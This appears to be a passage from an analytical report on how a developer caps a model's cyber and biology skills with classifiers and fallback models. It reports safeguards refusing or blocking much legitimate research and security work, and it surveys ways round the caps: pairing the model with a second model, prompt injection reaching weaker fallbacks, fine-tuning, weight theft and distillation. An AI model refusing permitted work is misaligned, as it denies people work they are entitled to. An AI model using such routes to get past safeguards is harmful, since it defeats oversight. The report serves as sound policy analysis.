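Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get the model to do one specific thing, from *universal jailbreaks*, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make universal ones so slow and expensive to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

Before the launch, outside researchers who were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak spent over 1,000 hours looking and found none. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

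Stronger classifiers on a single model may not stop people from getting exploits by using it with a second model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the release of Fable 5.1, reports that testers from Trajectory Labs sent the model some 6,500 requests over 74 hours without obtaining a working exploit from it alone. They obtained four exploits, each with the help of a second, weaker model. Testing one model at a time can therefore underestimate what a person with access to several models could do.

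The June dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
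- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

Only the first criterion measures whether a jailbreak breaks a cap. Breadth measures how many tasks the cap fails on, while ease of use and availability affect how many people could get past it and with how much effort. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass scores low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that makes its own incident look minor, although its partners include Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass. The June 30 draft gave no formula for combining the four scores. It also ties the first criterion to the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak would score lower a year later if public models had caught up.

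### False alarms and complaints

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This average is low because most people never ask about hacking or laboratory biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from outside testers who did. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The gap between these scores implies that it refused more than a third of the questions.

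The new classifier in July flagged even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has since reduced the number of interventions several times:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Narrower biology classifier, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

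By a rough estimate, Fable 5.2 interrupts cyber work about a sixth as often as Fable 5 did, though the two cyber figures cover different sets of products. Better classifiers don't explain the whole drop, since Anthropic attributes part of the September improvement to its decision to allow vulnerability finding. A looser threshold would also produce fewer blocks, but Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1.

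Classifiers can also lower scores on subjects they aren't meant to cover. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes tasks in physics simulation and formal proofs, and according to paddo, none of its 66 tasks is about cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on it and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models share all their parameters, and Anthropic attributed the gap to its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards.

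Researchers were among the first to complain. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash against Anthropic for rerouting biology and chemistry questions away from a model it had promoted for drug discovery. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

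Security workers have a similar problem, since defending a system often requires the same steps as attacking it. One commenter quoted by paddo had joined Anthropic's programme for defenders and still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. Another said that the programme lifts safeguards for a whole organisation rather than for individual users. Both accounts are anecdotes, but if the second is accurate, an attacker who took over any account at an approved organisation would get past the cap.

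### Attacks that reach the fallback model

Diverting a suspicious request to the older model can put the customer at risk. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and a model working for someone else reads and follows them. These instructions often look like hacking, so the classifiers tend to hand the task to the older model, which may be worse at resisting them.

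Anthropic tested how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks with its safeguards on, including classifiers that send suspicious requests to another model. In one set of attacks on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. With a stronger attacker, a weaker model answered 64% of the requests. All the successful attacks were on those requests, and none were on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus 4.8, because it received the most suspicious requests. But when a customer's request is sent to another model, its resistance to attack depends on that model.

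Fallback models also answer some requests that the stronger model would have refused. Anthropic found that this made Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behave slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1. A developer therefore has to test the model, classifiers and fallback together, as customers will use them.

### The tiers in November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research.

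The cyber programme also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so Anthropic now has restricted and less restricted versions of several models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on a test of rediscovering 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its cyber safeguards off.

OpenAI also reserves its most permissive cyber tools for vetted users, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It gave them separate versions of its models, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's tiers therefore differ partly in their weights, whereas Fable and Mythos have identical weights. This does not make the ordinary OpenAI model much safer if it is stolen, because refusal training does not remove the skill.

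Published scores don't show which company's top tier is more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but each company's score comes from its own set of tasks.

### Three designs compared

A developer can give the public less of a skill than selected users by putting one model behind classifiers. It could also train a separate, weaker model for the public, for example on filtered data, or publish the weights of such a model. The table shows how well the public's cap holds in each case.

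| Threat | One model behind classifiers | Separate weaker model, weights private | Weaker model, weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual prompts | Holds until someone finds a jailbreak | Holds if the skill is absent | Holds if the skill is absent |
| Fine-tuning | Can hold while the provider runs the classifiers | Holds until the model relearns the skill | Holds until the model relearns the skill, with nobody watching |
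| Stolen weights | Fails | Holds until the thief retrains the model | Theft is unnecessary |
| Distillation of answers | Holds in part | The copy starts with no more of the skill than the weaker model shows | The same, though copying is unnecessary |

Theft is the worst case for classifiers, because a thief can run the model without them and fine-tune away its refusals. Anthropic wrote in June that a well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biology skills without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't think such states were prioritizing this. Stealing only a weaker public model would give a thief less, but a company that also runs a stronger model for selected customers has to guard those weights too.

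A customer who fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface can undo its refusals but not remove the classifiers. Fine-tuning does change the activations, though, so a probe built for the original model may read them less accurately. The customer might also train the model to write in a way the second classifier doesn't recognise. The provider would therefore have to retest the classifiers on each fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning can teach a filtered model the skill itself, and in the experiments on small models this often took little data or money.

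A competitor could also try to distil Fable by training another model on its answers. Flagged questions about hacking would yield only Opus 4.8's answers, so the competitor couldn't copy the capped skill directly. But the programming answers would come from Fable, and the copy would have no classifiers. Since hacking skill has tended to rise with programming skill, the copy might exceed the cap after some extra training. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for distillation attempts and send those requests to a weaker model, but it has described attempts spread across thousands of fake accounts, which make a pattern harder to see.

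A developer that publishes a model's weights has to find out before release what skills fine-tuning could bring out, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. But outside researchers can examine a published model directly, and its users don't depend on a company's permission.

### The case for tiers and the case against

Supporters of tiers compare them with what the public would otherwise get. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that nobody was going to offer the public Mythos, so the alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of cases was using Opus all the time. Anthropic similarly argues that its broad biology filter let it release the model weeks or months earlier than a precise filter would have.

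Tiers also give defenders a head start. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery figures in scans of Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer bugs to find. Once a bug's fix is installed, attackers can't use that bug, whichever model they have. A provider can also change a classifier quickly. Anthropic had an improved one ready within 18 days of the suspension, without retraining Fable 5.

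The main objection is that one company decides who counts as a legitimate user. In September, only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1, although hospitals and software companies elsewhere face the same attackers. A small security firm or an independent researcher may also find it hard to pass a check designed for institutions. Even defenders with full access can lose it suddenly, as happened in the June suspension, which affected all users.

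Outsiders also can't easily check the cap. The Batch notes that a score with the classifiers on may become outdated, because Anthropic can adjust them at any time, while a score without them applies to a model the public can't use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

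A cap on one company's model also becomes less useful as other models improve. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing out that other companies' models could already find the flaws in Amazon's report. Five months later, Fable 5's cyber fallback was still Opus 4.8. If freely available models surpass Opus 4.8's cyber skill, the classifiers will keep inconveniencing defenders on tasks that attackers can do with those models. Anthropic will then have to either raise the cap or accept that inconvenience.
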